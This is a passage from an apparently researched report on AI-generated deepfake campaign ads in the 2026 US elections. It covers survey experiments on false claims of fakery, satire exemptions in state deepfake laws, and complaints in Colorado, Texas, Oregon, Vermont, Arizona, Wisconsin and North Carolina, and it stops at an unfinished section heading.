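Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025), in *The Liar's Dividend*, used five survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans to test whether politicians gain by dismissing real evidence as fake. They thought a false claim of fakery might work by making people unsure what is true or by rallying the politician's supporters against the accusers.

Williamson reports in *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability* that a politician in a scandal kept more support by calling a true story fake than by apologising or staying silent. The strategy worked with voters from different parties, but less well against video evidence. In another experiment, a fact-check could remove the benefit.

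The exception for video may not last. *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (2024) described claims of a deepfake as "currently" less believable against video than against text. People have less reason to trust video now that convincing fakes are no longer rare.

In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, some participants read a false warning that the video was a deepfake before watching the genuine recording of the actor's confession. Of these, 66 percent thought Carter guilty because of the video, compared with 90 percent of those who saw it without a warning. This suggests that false warnings can make people doubt real videos, but each group had fewer than 40 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

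This supports the warning from critics of California's 2019 law that a candidate could sue to make a genuine recording look fake. It also supports the case for Colorado's high standard of proof and Michigan's ban on preliminary injunctions.

General warnings are hard to justify on this evidence. When Clark and Lewandowsky told people only to be aware that deepfakes exist, viewers of the real confession became less sure of Carter's guilt, though no more likely to call the video fake. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, people watched one deepfake and four real videos after learning that at least one was fake. Only 21.6 percent identified the deepfake as the only fake, and nearly half called more than one video fake. State announcements telling voters to beware of deepfakes might therefore help politicians deny real recordings. Teaching people how to evaluate political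 media seems more promising, since Barari and colleagues found that political and digital literacy protected people better than short prompts did.

Nate Persily of Stanford told Axios, in *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), that as people consume more artificial media, they may become less able to tell true from false and may care less about the difference. Warning labels can't do much for viewers who don't care whether a video is fake.

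### From a survey to a campaign

None of these experiments measured votes. Most asked people for an opinion within minutes of watching a single video, while a voter may see an ad twenty times in October, hear the other side's reply and then vote weeks later. A fake's effect could grow with repetition or shrink after a reply.

The participants also paid closer attention than most voters do. Clark and Lewandowsky excluded people who couldn't answer a question about the end of the video, which removed 29 of the 222 respondents in their first experiment. Spearing and colleagues showed their warning alone on screen for at least five seconds. They expect real labels, which are easier to miss, to work less well.

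Using invented politicians makes an experiment easier to control, but participants have no history of voting for them. In a US Senate race, strong party loyalty would probably limit the effect of both fakes and labels. Spearing and colleagues also suggest that warnings might work better when a fake contradicts what viewers know about a famous person. A little-known candidate for county commission has neither strong party loyalty nor fame as protection, so the experiments may be a better guide to local races than to the national ones that get most of the attention.

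A more direct test would vary the labels on real ads and compare viewers' responses. Platforms could do this, but researchers have been losing access to platform data. Brennen and his colleagues found only 71 examples when they tried to collect AI-made political content from the 2024 campaign, according to CSMaP's *When it Comes to Understanding AI's Impact on Elections*.

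## Late 2025 to autumn 2026: AI campaign ads, parody and the satire exemptions

Some of the AI ads that campaigns and their allies released before the 2026 midterms were fantasies that nobody could mistake for news footage. Others showed a convincing copy of a real candidate speaking invented lines. State laws mainly regulate the convincing copies, so the ads that fall between the two are the hardest to judge.

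### Fantasies in Los Angeles and Michigan

Charles Curran, an AI filmmaker, made a video casting the Los Angeles mayoral candidate Spencer Pratt as Batman. In it, Mayor Karen Bass looks like the Joker and presides over an 18th-century French court until Pratt arrives with a crowd of residents armed with tomatoes. Washington Monthly reports that people outside the campaign made most of the pro-Pratt AI videos before the June 2026 primary, though Pratt shared some on X. In one by Damilare Sonoiki, a former writer for *The Simpsons*, a dishevelled character says they are voting for Bass "because I want to keep injecting in public parks".

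California's laws hardly applied to these videos. The 2019 law exempts satire, a court had blocked AB 2839, and AB 2355 requires AI notices only from political committees, which Curran and Sonoiki don't appear to be. The video most likely to have broken a rule was a less fanciful one, apparently from Pratt's own campaign, that imitated an attack ad by Bass. It carried no AI notice, although Pratt posted one in a reply. AB 2355 requires the notice on the ad itself, and reposts of the video would not have included the reply. Pratt could still have argued that an unpaid post isn't an ad.

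Michigan may require a label even on a campaign ad that is obviously fantasy. Hermani (2026), in *AI campaign ads are here. Is Michigan's new deepfake law ready?*, describes a six-minute online ad from the summer of 2026 by Perry Johnson, a 78-year-old businessman running for governor as a Republican. In the ad, Johnson dodges punches from a rival, John James. The labelling rule in the state's campaign finance law covers paid ads like this one, but the election law probably didn't apply, because no reasonable viewer would believe the fight was real.

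Aric Nesbitt, another Republican candidate for governor, turned the notice into a joke. His ad of 9 June shows him driving a tractor towards Governor Gretchen Whitmer, who has fallen over. An AI copy of the attorney general, Dana Nessel, then announces that Michigan law "requires me to tell you" that AI generated the video. Nessel herself is one of the people who can sue under the election law. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) describes a similar ad from October by Stacy Garrity, the Republican candidate for governor of Pennsylvania, in which a fake Governor Josh Shapiro credits "big, beautiful data centers" for the AI that made it.

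The judges who struck down the California and Hawaii laws thought that a label would spoil the joke in a satire. Nesbitt and Garrity found ways to avoid that problem, but they could choose how to deliver the notice, and they would have had less freedom under California's type-size rule.

### Staged scenes with real politicians

In January 2026 Senator John Cornyn's campaign released a 30-second ad against Wesley Hunt, a congressman challenging him in the Texas Republican primary. It shows an AI version of Hunt in invented scenes with a Pomeranian, to suggest that he is a "show dog". The Texas Tribune (2026) found no disclosure of AI use in the ad. Texas doesn't require one, and its 2019 deepfake law could not apply because this was a federal race and the primary was more than 30 days away.

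On the day Cornyn's campaign released its AI ad, a television station asked him about an AI ad by another rival, Ken Paxton, in which Cornyn dances with the Democratic congresswoman Jasmine Crockett. He said people who see a phony AI ad must think "the whole thing's phony, including the message". For *John Cornyn’s Campaign Uses Very Tactic He Called ‘Phony’ The Same Day*, the Daily Caller News Foundation asked his campaign about the contradiction. A spokesman replied that the only phony thing was Hunt's claim to be a MAGA Republican. Hunt said he found most AI ads "pretty entertaining".

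The Hunt ad looks fairly realistic, but a viewer who believed it would mainly conclude that Hunt owned a small dog. An ad about Representative Thomas Massie of Kentucky could have done more damage. MAGA KY, a super PAC (a group that can raise unlimited money if it works independently of candidates), ran it shortly before the Republican primary in May 2026. Fake security footage and tabloid-style photos show Massie holding hands with two Democratic congresswomen, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Ilhan Omar, as they check into a hotel. The headline is "Thomas Massie caught in a throuple!" White text at the bottom reads "This satirical ad was created with artificial intelligence."

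Massie called the ad "beyond the pale" and an insult to older voters who don't know about AI, according to WKMS's *AI ‘deepfake’ ads attack Massie and Gallrein in northern Kentucky GOP primary* (2026). Kentucky's law gave him little recourse. It lets a candidate ask a court to make the sponsor add a "clear and conspicuous" disclosure, but it doesn't ban the deepfake itself. Since the ad already had a notice, Massie could only have argued that viewers were unlikely to see it.

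Massie's opponent, Ed Gallrein, a retired Navy SEAL, may have had the better claim under Kentucky's law. An ad by a pro-Massie group, Kentucky 4th PAC, showed Gallrein running from a battlefield while Donald Trump shot at unseen enemies, and it had no apparent AI notice. A veteran whose statement Gallrein's campaign circulated called it a "Disneyland AI cartoon". The law may have been more useful against this cartoonish ad than against a realistic one about an affair, if a court accepted the cartoonish scenes as synthetic media.

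In Michigan's US Senate race, the campaign of Republican Mike Rogers posted a video on X that Pluribus News cited as an example of AI campaign content. Such a video would need a label if it ran as a paid ad. The super PAC Front Line Action later made a much harsher ad about the Democratic candidate, Abdul El-Sayed. It includes a fabricated family photo of him with the podcaster Hasan Piker and four women in niqabs, and a board game with cards such as "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11".

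The ad carried written and spoken notices that it was made at least partly with AI. The notices seem to satisfy Michigan's campaign finance law but perhaps not its election law, because a viewer who knows the ad used AI somewhere may still believe the family photo is real.

### Invented speeches in Georgia and Texas

Mike Collins released an ad about Senator Jon Ossoff on 10 November 2025, according to AccessWDUN's *Rep. Collins unveils AI ad criticizing Sen. Ossoff over government shutdown* (2025). Collins's campaign animated Ossoff's official Senate portrait and added an AI copy of his voice. The fake Ossoff says he has just voted to keep the government shut down, as the real senator had, and then dismisses people who receive food aid: "Don't think they're at my New York or California fundraisers, so who cares?"

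The ad had a small AI disclaimer, but to read it on a phone, viewers had to open the video in full screen and then click again to remove a caption that covered it (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Jon Ossoff warned about deepfakes. Now he is one*, 2025). Georgia has no election deepfake law. Two Republican state representatives, Todd Jones and Brad Thomas, twice got a bill through the House that would have required clear disclosure and banned AI videos in the last 60 days before an election, but it died in the Senate both times. Both men had endorsed Collins. In 2026 legislators again did not pass a law, because of free-speech concerns. That autumn the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC, ran unlabelled AI ads of Ossoff getting beauty treatments.

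In Texas, a party committee, an outside group and an opponent's campaign all made AI ads about James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate. The National Republican Senatorial Committee's ad of 11 March 2026 lasts 85 seconds. A narrator calls it a "dramatic reading" of Talarico's old posts, but the AI-generated Talarico also admires them. In *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico as phony videos proliferate*, Dale found no evidence that the real Talarico ever made comments such as "oh, this one is so touching". An "AI GENERATED" notice stays on screen for almost the whole ad, mostly in small, faint type.

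Citizens for Sanity, a conservative nonprofit, posted six less realistic AI ads in June. In one, Talarico wears a dress like Julie Andrews's in *The Sound of Music* and sings about changing children's gender. In another, he rolls out a welcome mat at the border for armed men with tattoos. *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) traced the mat to his real remark that the border should have a "giant welcome mat out front, and a lock on the door", but the ad left out the lock. The song is further from the truth, since Talarico says he opposes gender reassignment surgery for minors.

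Paxton, who had beaten Cornyn for the Republican nomination, released an ad called "King James" in September. In it, a fake Talarico defaces a Bible with a crayon, recites, "In the beginning God was non-binary, and he wasn't a Christian," and adds that God created six genders. The real Talarico did say in a debate on school sports that God is nonbinary, and later explained that he meant God transcends gender. He also said in a committee debate that there were six biological sexes, referring to people with chromosomal variations, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

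The Advocate's *Ken Paxton’s new anti-trans attack on James Talarico is literally fake* (2026) explains that Paxton's campaign took such remarks out of context, changed some of the wording and combined them into a speech Talarico never gave. Paxton appears at the end of the ad to approve the message, so viewers know who paid for it. Neither The Advocate nor Solender mentions an AI label.

Texas's law covered none of these ads, because it applies only to state races. Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick was in a state race, but the law's 30-day window hadn't opened when he posted an AI ad over the Labor Day weekend, so the law didn't cover that ad at the time either. The ad shows his opponent, Vikki Goodwin, at a college football game proposing taxes on brisket and happiness. Talarico had tried to remove the window when he was a state legislator. His bill, *H.B. No. 2795*, would still have required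 prosecutors to prove an intent to deceive.

### How campaigns defended the ads

Sponsors mostly defended their ads as either satire or accurate. MAGA KY's notice about Massie called the ad satire, and Paxton's ad of Cornyn dancing ended with tiny text describing the AI footage as "satire that does not represent real events". A source familiar with the Senate committee's thinking told Dale that the committee's ad used Talarico's "real words" and only visualised them, but had no comment on the added remarks. Front Line Action defended its ad as "grounded in El-Sayed's own public statements" and in records about people linked to his campaign.

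It's hard to defend the same scene as both satirical and accurate, because viewers aren't supposed to believe that a satirical scene happened but are supposed to believe at least what an accurate one implies. Kat Wall, a Republican candidate for the Texas House, came close to combining the two defences. Her video used deepfakes of Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping to mock her opponent's voting record, and a narrator called it a parody at the end. Her campaign told The Texas Tribune that it used AI only for points it could document. That is reasonable, since satire can have a factual basis, but the documents would support only the claims about the voting record, not anything the fake characters say.

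Collins's campaign relied on neither defence. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Ossoff pledges not to use deepfake campaign videos, while Collins digs in* (2025), the campaign said it was "very pleased" that the ad had people talking about Ossoff and the shutdown, and promised to keep using "all methods permissible under the law". The state had no election deepfake law, so this commitment placed very few limits on the campaign.

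### What a satire exemption adds

Most state election deepfake laws cover only believable fakes, so the Batman video is legal under them whether or not it is satire. A satire exemption matters only if a joke is realistic enough to fool people, or if the law also requires labels on AI content that fools nobody.

The exemption's effect then depends on what "satire" means. If it has the same narrow meaning as "parody" does in court, the exemption adds nothing to a law that covers only believable fakes, because no video can be both parody and believable. If it has its everyday meaning, the exemption also protects deadpan fakes that some viewers believe. That reading would benefit both The Babylon Bee and a campaign that wanted to pass off a forgery as a joke.

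California's 2019 law exempts media that "constitutes satire or parody", without defining either term. AB 2839 instead required a notice on parody videos. Montana's SB 25 (2025) exempts a deepfake that "reasonably constitutes satire or parody". The word "reasonably" suggests that a sponsor can't qualify just by calling an ad satire, but it also means that a judge has to decide whether the ad can reasonably be considered satire or parody.

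Texas and Minnesota have no satire exemption, and neither did Hawaii's law, which a court struck down. The section of Kentucky law on candidates' lawsuits, the Kentucky Legislature's *Action against use of synthetic media in electioneering communication*, has no exemption either, and an amendment that took effect in July 2026 didn't add one. The omission matters less in Kentucky than in Minnesota, because a satirist who loses a lawsuit in Kentucky must add a label and may have to pay the candidate's legal fees, while one convicted in Minnesota could go to jail.

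The burden of proof may decide close cases. A Kentucky candidate must prove by clear and convincing evidence that an ad uses synthetic media, but the sponsor must prove that its label was clear enough. Montana holds plaintiffs to the same standard. Montana's law doesn't specify whether the candidate must prove that an ad isn't satire or the sponsor must prove that it is, so a judge could require either. Evidence about whether an ad is satire is rarely clear and convincing, so whoever has to provide it will often lose. In Texas and Minnesota the offences are criminal, so a defendant needs only to create a reasonable doubt about whether he meant to deceive anyone or whether the fake was believable.

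### Would a reasonable viewer believe it?

To apply the usual test, a judge must first decide how careful a reasonable viewer is. Angie Holan, who directs the International Fact-Checking Network, told The Texas Tribune that many people mistake parody for real content because they are busy and scrolling quickly. The Washington Times (2026) reported that researchers on ageing and deception agreed with Massie's concern about older voters. But almost all satire would lose its protection if the test were whether the most easily fooled viewers believed it.

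The costumes and tomatoes in the Batman video make it obvious within seconds that it is parody, even with the sound off and no label. Curran harshly judges how Bass runs the city, but viewers can disagree with that judgement without checking whether any event in the video happened.

**The Ossoff speech** is not parody under this test. Senators often record short messages about their votes, and Ossoff had in fact cast this one. Patricia Murphy, a columnist at The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, learned of the video from a friend who couldn't believe what Ossoff was saying in it. Collins's best argument is that no senator would publicly say "who cares?" about people who need help to buy food. But genuine recordings often shock people too, so a reaction like the friend's doesn't show that a viewer can tell the video is fake.

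A more visible label might have changed the result. In the Minnesota case, the judge found that the law did not cover Kohls's videos because their titles and notices identified them as parody. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Voters back AI rules as campaigns’ fake videos, deepfakes prompt concerns* (2026) reports that Collins's disclaimer marked the video as a spoof. That disclaimer could hardly have had the same effect on phone users who never saw it.

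The Senate committee's Talarico ad is a harder case because it mixes real quotations with invented ones. Hany Farid, the Berkeley forensics expert, called it "hyper-realistic" and didn't notice the label when he first watched. A reasonable viewer could therefore believe that Talarico had filmed himself reading his posts. That would be false, but it may not matter much, since he did write them. The invented comments matter more, because they suggest he is still delighted by posts from years ago.

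A law whose only test is whether the depicted event happened would cover the whole ad. California's 2019 law applies only if the fake also gives viewers a fundamentally different understanding than the original would. Under a similar test, the committee could cite the accurate quotations, Talarico could cite the invented line "oh, I love this one too", and a judge would have to decide how much a few invented words changed the meaning of the rest.

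Paxton's Bible ad shows a gap in the reasonable-viewer test. Few people would believe that a candidate had filmed himself scribbling on a Bible with a crayon, so Paxton could argue that the ad is obvious parody. But viewers who realize the scene is fake may still think that the lines are quotations, especially if they have heard Talarico say on the news that God is nonbinary. They can't tell from the ad which lines he said and which the campaign wrote. Judges would miss this if they considered only whether the scene looks real, so they could consider separately whether viewers would believe that the scene happened and whether they would believe that Talarico said the words.

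### Exemptions that are too wide or too narrow

If sponsors could exempt an ad just by calling it satire, almost any attack ad would qualify, because attack ads have always exaggerated. A campaign could forge a bribery confession, add one absurd line and call the result a joke. Axios reported that a Republican campaign for governor of New York called its AI ad satire after Democrats complained that it lacked a label. Holan thinks people who make fake ads are too often happy for viewers to take the ads literally.

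A narrow satire exemption can suppress comedy even if nobody is convicted. In July 2026 Oregon's secretary of state began investigating ads by Jonathan Lockwood, who had run for Congress. One shows Representative Janelle Bynum and Governor Tina Kotek, with glowing red eyes, chasing frightened children, according to Axios' *AI deepfakes test Oregon election law* (2026). Oregon's law covers only realistic fakes, so Lockwood has a strong defence. But an investigation takes time and may require a lawyer, so someone less interested in publicity might delete the video.

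FIRE made a similar objection to HB 556, a Texas bill that it thought would criminalise far more political speech than was necessary to protect elections. In Fox 26 Houston's *Cornyn campaign targets Paxton with AI-generated ‘Love Shack’ parody ad*, Seth Chandler, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that with AI ads "the cure is worse than the disease", or may be, if using AI becomes a reason to censor a message. Scott Babwah Brennen told Jackson that he sees AI parodies as part of a centuries-old tradition of political satire.

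States could reduce both risks by leaving the word "satire" out of their laws and regulating only fakes that a reasonable viewer would believe, with a clearly visible label as a complete defence. Nobody would then have to decide whether an ad was funny. The Batman video would need no label, MAGA KY could run its ad about Massie if viewers could easily read the notice, and Collins would have to move his disclaimer out from under the caption.

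That rule would still burden deadpan comedians, who need the audience to be unsure for a moment, and the rulings in California and Hawaii suggest that courts would object to requiring them to add a label. A legislature could protect most of them by applying the rule only to campaigns, parties and political committees, as AB 2355 does. But supporters could then make realistic fakes on their own, and the campaign could share them. Pratt shared supporters' videos this way, though nobody would have mistaken those for real.

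## Summer and autumn 2026: complaints, investigations and legal threats by candidates

Disputes over AI campaign ads reached officials, courts or lawyers in at least nine states in 2026. Outside Montana, only one is known to have ended in a decision on whether an ad broke a state's deepfake law, and that decision favoured the group that made the ad. A local news site reported the decision on 25 November, 22 days after the election. No court appears to have ordered an ad taken down under a state deepfake law.

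### The first complaint in Colorado

In June the Independence Institute, a libertarian think tank, released a 45-second video showing an AI copy of Cathy Kipp, a Democratic state senator in Colorado. The fake Kipp works as a supermarket cashier and refuses to give a customer change because management has decided to keep all change to fund education. The institute was campaigning against Proposition NN, a November ballot measure that would let the state keep tax revenue it would otherwise have to refund, and spend it on public schools. Kipp, who was running for re-election, had sponsored the bill that put the measure on the ballot.

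Colorado Newsline's *Colorado Senator Cathy Kipp submits first complaint under state's deepfake disclosure law* reports that the video disclosed its use of AI in a small notice, visible for about three seconds, that read "AI generated content because who gets a human cashier these days?" Colorado's law requires different wording in much larger type.

Kipp complained to the secretary of state on 5 August, 90 days before the election and the first day of the law's election window. The Colorado General Assembly lists her among the law's House sponsors. She said it was "disturbing and wrong" to make a deepfake of someone without their consent. But the law doesn't require consent, and the institute could have kept the video online all autumn by adding the prescribed notice and metadata.

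The secretary of state's office decided on 19 August to investigate, with a deadline of 18 September. The video was still online on 24 August. In September the office's Elections Division found that the institute had "failed to include the clear and conspicuous disclaimer required by law", according to Focal News' *Colorado Hearing Officer Tosses Deepfake Complaint Against Independence Institute* (2026). The case then went to a hearing officer, Macon Cowles.

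Cowles agreed that the notice was too small and too brief, but he dismissed the complaint because the law excludes satire and parody. The law defines neither term, so he had to decide for himself whether the video qualified. The division argued that the video was political advocacy and didn't parody anything identifiable that Kipp had said or done. David Lane, the institute's lawyer, answered that no reasonable person would take the events in the video as real.

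Neither of the division's points was strong. Political satire is usually also advocacy, so an exemption that excluded advocacy would cover very little satire. The video also had an identifiable target. According to CBS News Colorado's *Colorado state lawmaker files complaint over a deepfake video*, the institute made it in response to Kipp's remarks on the Senate floor in April, when legislators were debating whether to ask voters to give up their refunds.

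Lane's argument, though, would make the exemption unnecessary for this video. The law covers only AI content that "falsely appears to be authentic or truthful", as quoted in the Colorado Department of Law's *Political Advertising "Deepfakes"* (2024), so if nobody could believe the cashier scene, the video wasn't a deepfake. Cowles's reading of the exemption matters more for a deadpan joke that some viewers believe, because it would let the joke's maker omit the label.

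In October, CBS News' *Deepfake ad of Colorado state senator prompts first-of-its-kind court case* (2026) had described the dispute as precedent-setting. A hearing officer's decision doesn't bind a court, but two other deepfake complaints were still awaiting review in Colorado, and anyone defending those ads will surely cite the decision. Kipp can't refile her complaint. Voters approved Proposition NN despite the video, but the result can't show whether the video changed any votes.

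### When the 30 days begin in Texas

On 19 September, Vikki Goodwin, the Democratic candidate for lieutenant governor of Texas, filed a complaint with the Travis County Sheriff's Office about two AI ads from the campaign of the Republican incumbent, Dan Patrick. One was the football ad from the Labor Day weekend, in which the fake Goodwin wears a shirt reading "taxes" instead of "Texas", according to *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* by Walker (2026). The ad also mocked two other Democrats. The San Antonio Current describes a fake Gina Hinojosa, the candidate for governor, demanding permits for the finger guns that Texas Tech fans make, and a fake James Talarico eating tofu at a Texas A&M game.

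Texas's 2019 law gives candidates no right to sue over deepfakes of themselves, so Goodwin could use it only by filing a criminal complaint. She swore in an affidavit that she had not said or done what the video showed and that Patrick had posted it to deceive Texans, injure a candidate or influence the result. Patrick's spokesman, Allen Blakemore, called the material "an obvious parody produced to entertain". He added that the campaign had not published or distributed any of it within 30 days of the election.

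That second defence depends on what the law means by "within 30 days of an election". Thirty days before election day, 3 November, is 4 October, so on that reading Patrick's campaign was about two weeks outside the window. Goodwin counts back from the start of in-person early voting on 19 October, so her window opens on 19 September, the day she filed. The videos were still public that day, and her communications director, Sophia Mirto, told Leggio that Patrick's campaign took them down the next day.

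Goodwin's reading is sensible in that people who vote on 19 October can't change their votes if they learn a week later that a video was fake, and a law meant to protect voters should protect them too. But most people would say that the election was on 3 November, and courts usually resolve real doubt about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. Patrick's reading also gives early voters some protection, since the law would still cover the 15 days before early voting begins.

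Goodwin's count also stops at early voting for no clear reason. She pointed out that mail ballots were about to go out, and federal law requires states to send ballots to military and overseas voters 45 days before a federal election, which was also 19 September. If an election begins when the first ballots go out, the window opened on 20 August and the Labor Day posting fell inside it. Campaigns cannot easily tell what they may post if a criminal law's start date depends on which voters a prosecutor has in mind. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 401* would have avoided the problem by deleting the 30-day limit.

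Even if prosecutors had won the argument about dates, they would have had to show that leaving a post online counts as publishing or distributing it, because the football ad first appeared about two weeks before 19 September. They would also have had to prove that Patrick meant to deceive people with a scene in which his opponent proposes a "nostalgia surcharge" at a football game. The law has no satire exemption, but the intent requirement has much the same effect here.

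No charge appears to have followed by early December. Mirto said the removal seemed "like an admission of guilt". The removal could just as well have been due to caution about 4 October, or a decision that a football joke had gone on long enough.

As lieutenant governor, Patrick presides over the state Senate, so he has some influence over whether anyone clarifies the law. The Senate never assigned HB 366, a House-passed bill on deceptive political ads, to a committee, the Dallas Observer reported. Dade Phelan, the subject of a doctored mailer in 2024, had argued for the bill on the House floor. Some critics thought its penalties would infringe political speech, so self-interest isn't necessarily why it failed.

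### Investigations in Oregon and Vermont

OPB's *Oregon's law on AI-generated political ads faces test* (2026) reported on 9 July that state election officials were investigating Jonathan Lockwood, who had already lost the Republican primary for Oregon's 5th Congressional District. They were examining whether his ads broke the 2024 law requiring campaigns to disclose manipulated media. Besides the ad with the glowing red eyes, Lockwood had one that showed Representative Janelle Bynum in a McDonald's uniform, handing a drag queen the keys to a girls' locker room and saying "Don't let me down".

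The secretary of state's office investigated after receiving a complaint. Lockwood called the investigation censorship and wrote to officials that the ads were too outlandish for anyone to mistake them for reality. This argument is relevant because the law covers only realistic fakes. It is stronger for the red eyes than for the uniform, which looks odd but not impossible, though the rest of that scene makes it fairly clear that the image is a joke. As a candidate for Congress, Lockwood could also have argued that federal campaign law overrides the state's disclosure rule.

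Lockwood faced a possible fine of up to $10,000. The office told Axios in August that the investigation was still open, and no outcome appears to have been made public by early December. A finding against him could still guide future campaigns, but it would come too late to help voters who saw his ads before the May primary.

Vermont's deepfake law was six months old when a federal judge stopped the state from investigating someone over an AI video that mocked a member of Congress. The main account is *Democrat AG Targeted a Content Creator for Bashing Leftist Candidate* (Charles, 2026), published by the conservative site Townhall and republished by the Baltimore radio station WCBM (2026). It describes the video as satirical, which is Townhall's own judgement.

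The maker of the Vermont video got a fast court order against the state, the kind of order that supporters of these laws had hoped candidates would get against deepfakes. In Montana, two legislators complained about AI-altered mailers, and a judge similarly ruled that the state couldn't enforce its law against the former lawmaker responsible or his political committee, as O'Neil (2026) reported in *Judge rules against enforcing AI labeling in political mailer lawsuit*.

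### Fake supporters and other complaints in Arizona

On 11 September *Arizona Democratic lawmaker* (Rummel and Barchenger, 2026) reported that Lorena Austin, a Democratic state representative, had said that images of a campaign named "Demócratas por Biggs" were deepfakes. The images, shared on social media, promoted Andy Biggs, the Republican candidate for governor. Three days later Axios reported that a dispute in the East Valley, the suburbs east of Phoenix, could test Arizona's deepfake law. This was probably the same dispute, because Austin represents part of Mesa, the East Valley's largest city.

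By 21 September people had also complained to the secretary of state about roadside signs from Turning Point PAC, a conservative political committee, that read "Democrats for Biggs" in English and Spanish, according to *Complaints filed against Turning Point's 'Democrats for Biggs' campaign signs* (Beck, 2026). Neither complaint appears to have produced a ruling before the election.

These kinds of deception could all leave a voter with the same false belief about who supports Biggs, but a deepfake law would treat them differently. An image that puts a real Democratic politician at a Biggs event she never attended is a typical election deepfake, though one that makes Biggs look good. If the image shows a crowd of people who don't exist, many state laws wouldn't cover it. A printed slogan isn't a deepfake, even if no Democrat supports Biggs.

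In July, Joseph Chaplik, a Republican former state legislator running for Congress, sued a political committee for defamation, saying that its attack ads misstated his voting record and broke Arizona's laws on AI images, according to *Joseph Chaplik sues for defamation over dark-money PAC's attack ads* (Fischer, 2026). Combining the claims makes sense because a court that found the AI images lawful could still decide that the ads misstated his votes, and claims about a voting record are easier to check than most claims in an attack ad. But as a candidate he would have to prove actual malice, and nothing suggests that he got a ruling before the vote.

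A third Arizona complaint has little to do with deepfake laws. Raw Story's *Dem congressional candidate files bombshell election interference complaint with state AG* (2026) reported in June that Noah Kai Newkirk, a Democrat running for Congress, had accused Israel of using AI to interfere in the party's primary. Even if the allegation is true, a state disclosure law would be of little use against a foreign government.

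### Letters to Derrick Van Orden and Michael Lee

In August Derrick Van Orden, a Republican congressman from Wisconsin, posted a video on X in which an AI copy of his Democratic opponent, Rebecca Cooke, promises to exploit "as much corruption as possible" and to provide free healthcare for everyone in the country illegally. Cooke never said either, according to Walker. In a cease-and-desist letter on 30 September, her lawyers accused Van Orden of a pattern of misleading AI videos that show her saying things she never said. Such a letter demands that the recipient stop and implies that a lawsuit may follow otherwise, but it has no legal force.

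Van Orden replied publicly with an AI video of a duck in a Democratic Socialists of America T-shirt yelling "cease and desist". Walker reported on 2 October that Van Orden's team had not answered a request for comment. No lawsuit appears to have followed.

Wisconsin's law probably couldn't have helped Cooke. It is a 2024 disclosure law on political audio and video, and it is part of the state's campaign finance code, which regulates committees and candidates for state and local office. Candidates for Congress register with the FEC instead. To apply the law to Van Orden, a state official would have had to show that it covered him, that federal law didn't override it, and perhaps that a post on his own X account was a communication it regulates. Even then, Cooke would have got a label on the video but no right under the law to make him delete it.

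She had a better argument under federal law. Because Van Orden was himself a candidate, she could have argued, as Jon Ossoff could in Georgia, that a rival had broken the federal ban on impersonating a campaign. But the FEC still lacked the quorum it needed to decide such a complaint.

Cooke's remaining option was to sue for defamation. Van Orden knew that she hadn't recorded the video, which would help her prove actual malice. He could reply that nobody could have taken the line about profiting from corruption literally, because no real candidate would announce such a plan. The healthcare line is less absurd, and a viewer who had heard Republicans attack Democrats on that subject for years might well believe it.

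North Carolina has no election deepfake law. In August Jessica Bichler, a Democrat running for the state Senate, sent her own cease-and-desist letter to the incumbent, Michael Lee, over his AI-generated ads. State deepfake laws cover state legislative races, so a law like Colorado's would have let Bichler file a complaint that officials had to consider. Without one, she could write a letter, sue for defamation or talk to reporters, which were much the same options available to Cooke, who lived in a state with a law.

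The known disputes are as follows, leaving out Montana's.

| State | The ad | Law or claim | Who complained, and to whom | Defence | Outcome by early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Cathy Kipp as a cashier who keeps people's change | 2024 disclosure law | Kipp, to the secretary of state | Satire that nobody would believe | Hearing officer dismissed the complaint |
| Texas | Vikki Goodwin proposing taxes at a football game | 2019 prohibition law | Goodwin, to the Travis County sheriff | Parody, posted before the 30-day window | Campaign deleted the ads; no known charge |
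| Oregon | Janelle Bynum and Tina Kotek chasing children; Bynum in a McDonald's uniform | 2024 disclosure law | A complainant, to the secretary of state | Too outlandish to mistake for reality | No known outcome |
| Vermont | A member of Congress in a mocking AI video | Probably the 2026 disclosure law | The attorney general investigated | Satire | Federal judge blocked the investigation |
| Arizona | "Demócratas por Biggs" images and signs | Possibly the state's deepfake law | Lorena Austin, publicly; others, to the secretary of state | Unknown | No known ruling |
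| Arizona | Attack ads on Joseph Chaplik | Defamation and AI-image laws | Chaplik, in a lawsuit | Unknown | No known ruling |
| Wisconsin | Rebecca Cooke praising corruption | State law probably doesn't apply | Cooke's lawyers, to Derrick Van Orden | A mocking video of a duck | No known lawsuit |
| North Carolina | Michael Lee's AI ads | No deepfake law | Jessica Bichler, to Lee | Unknown | No known lawsuit |

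### Too slow for the election

Kipp did almost everything a complainant could do to get a quick answer. She filed on the first possible day, against a named organisation that didn't deny making the video, under a law that sets deadlines for officials. The office still took two weeks to decide whether to investigate and had another month to finish, which left 46 days before the election. The hearing and the decision took the rest of the campaign and apparently longer. If she had discovered the video in October, she would have had no realistic prospect of a decision in time.

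Colorado's law let her ask a district court for an order against the video, which in theory would have been faster, but she seems not to have tried. A judge would have had to apply the same undefined satire exemption as Cowles, in less time. Given how the complaint ended, a hasty order against the video might well have been a mistake.

The election window also delays complaints. Kipp's video came out in June and Goodwin's over the Labor Day weekend, and each woman filed on what she counted as the first day the law applied. Kipp could rely on Colorado's guidance about ads released before the window, while Goodwin had to argue that the window had opened. By the time they filed, both ads had had weeks to circulate lawfully.

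Goodwin's complaint had the weakest legal basis but got the quickest result. Patrick's campaign removed the ads a day later, before anyone could have investigated. That may have been what Goodwin mainly wanted, but it left Texas with no ruling on what "within 30 days of an election" means. The next candidate can post a deepfake in September and make the same argument.

### Who pays and who investigates

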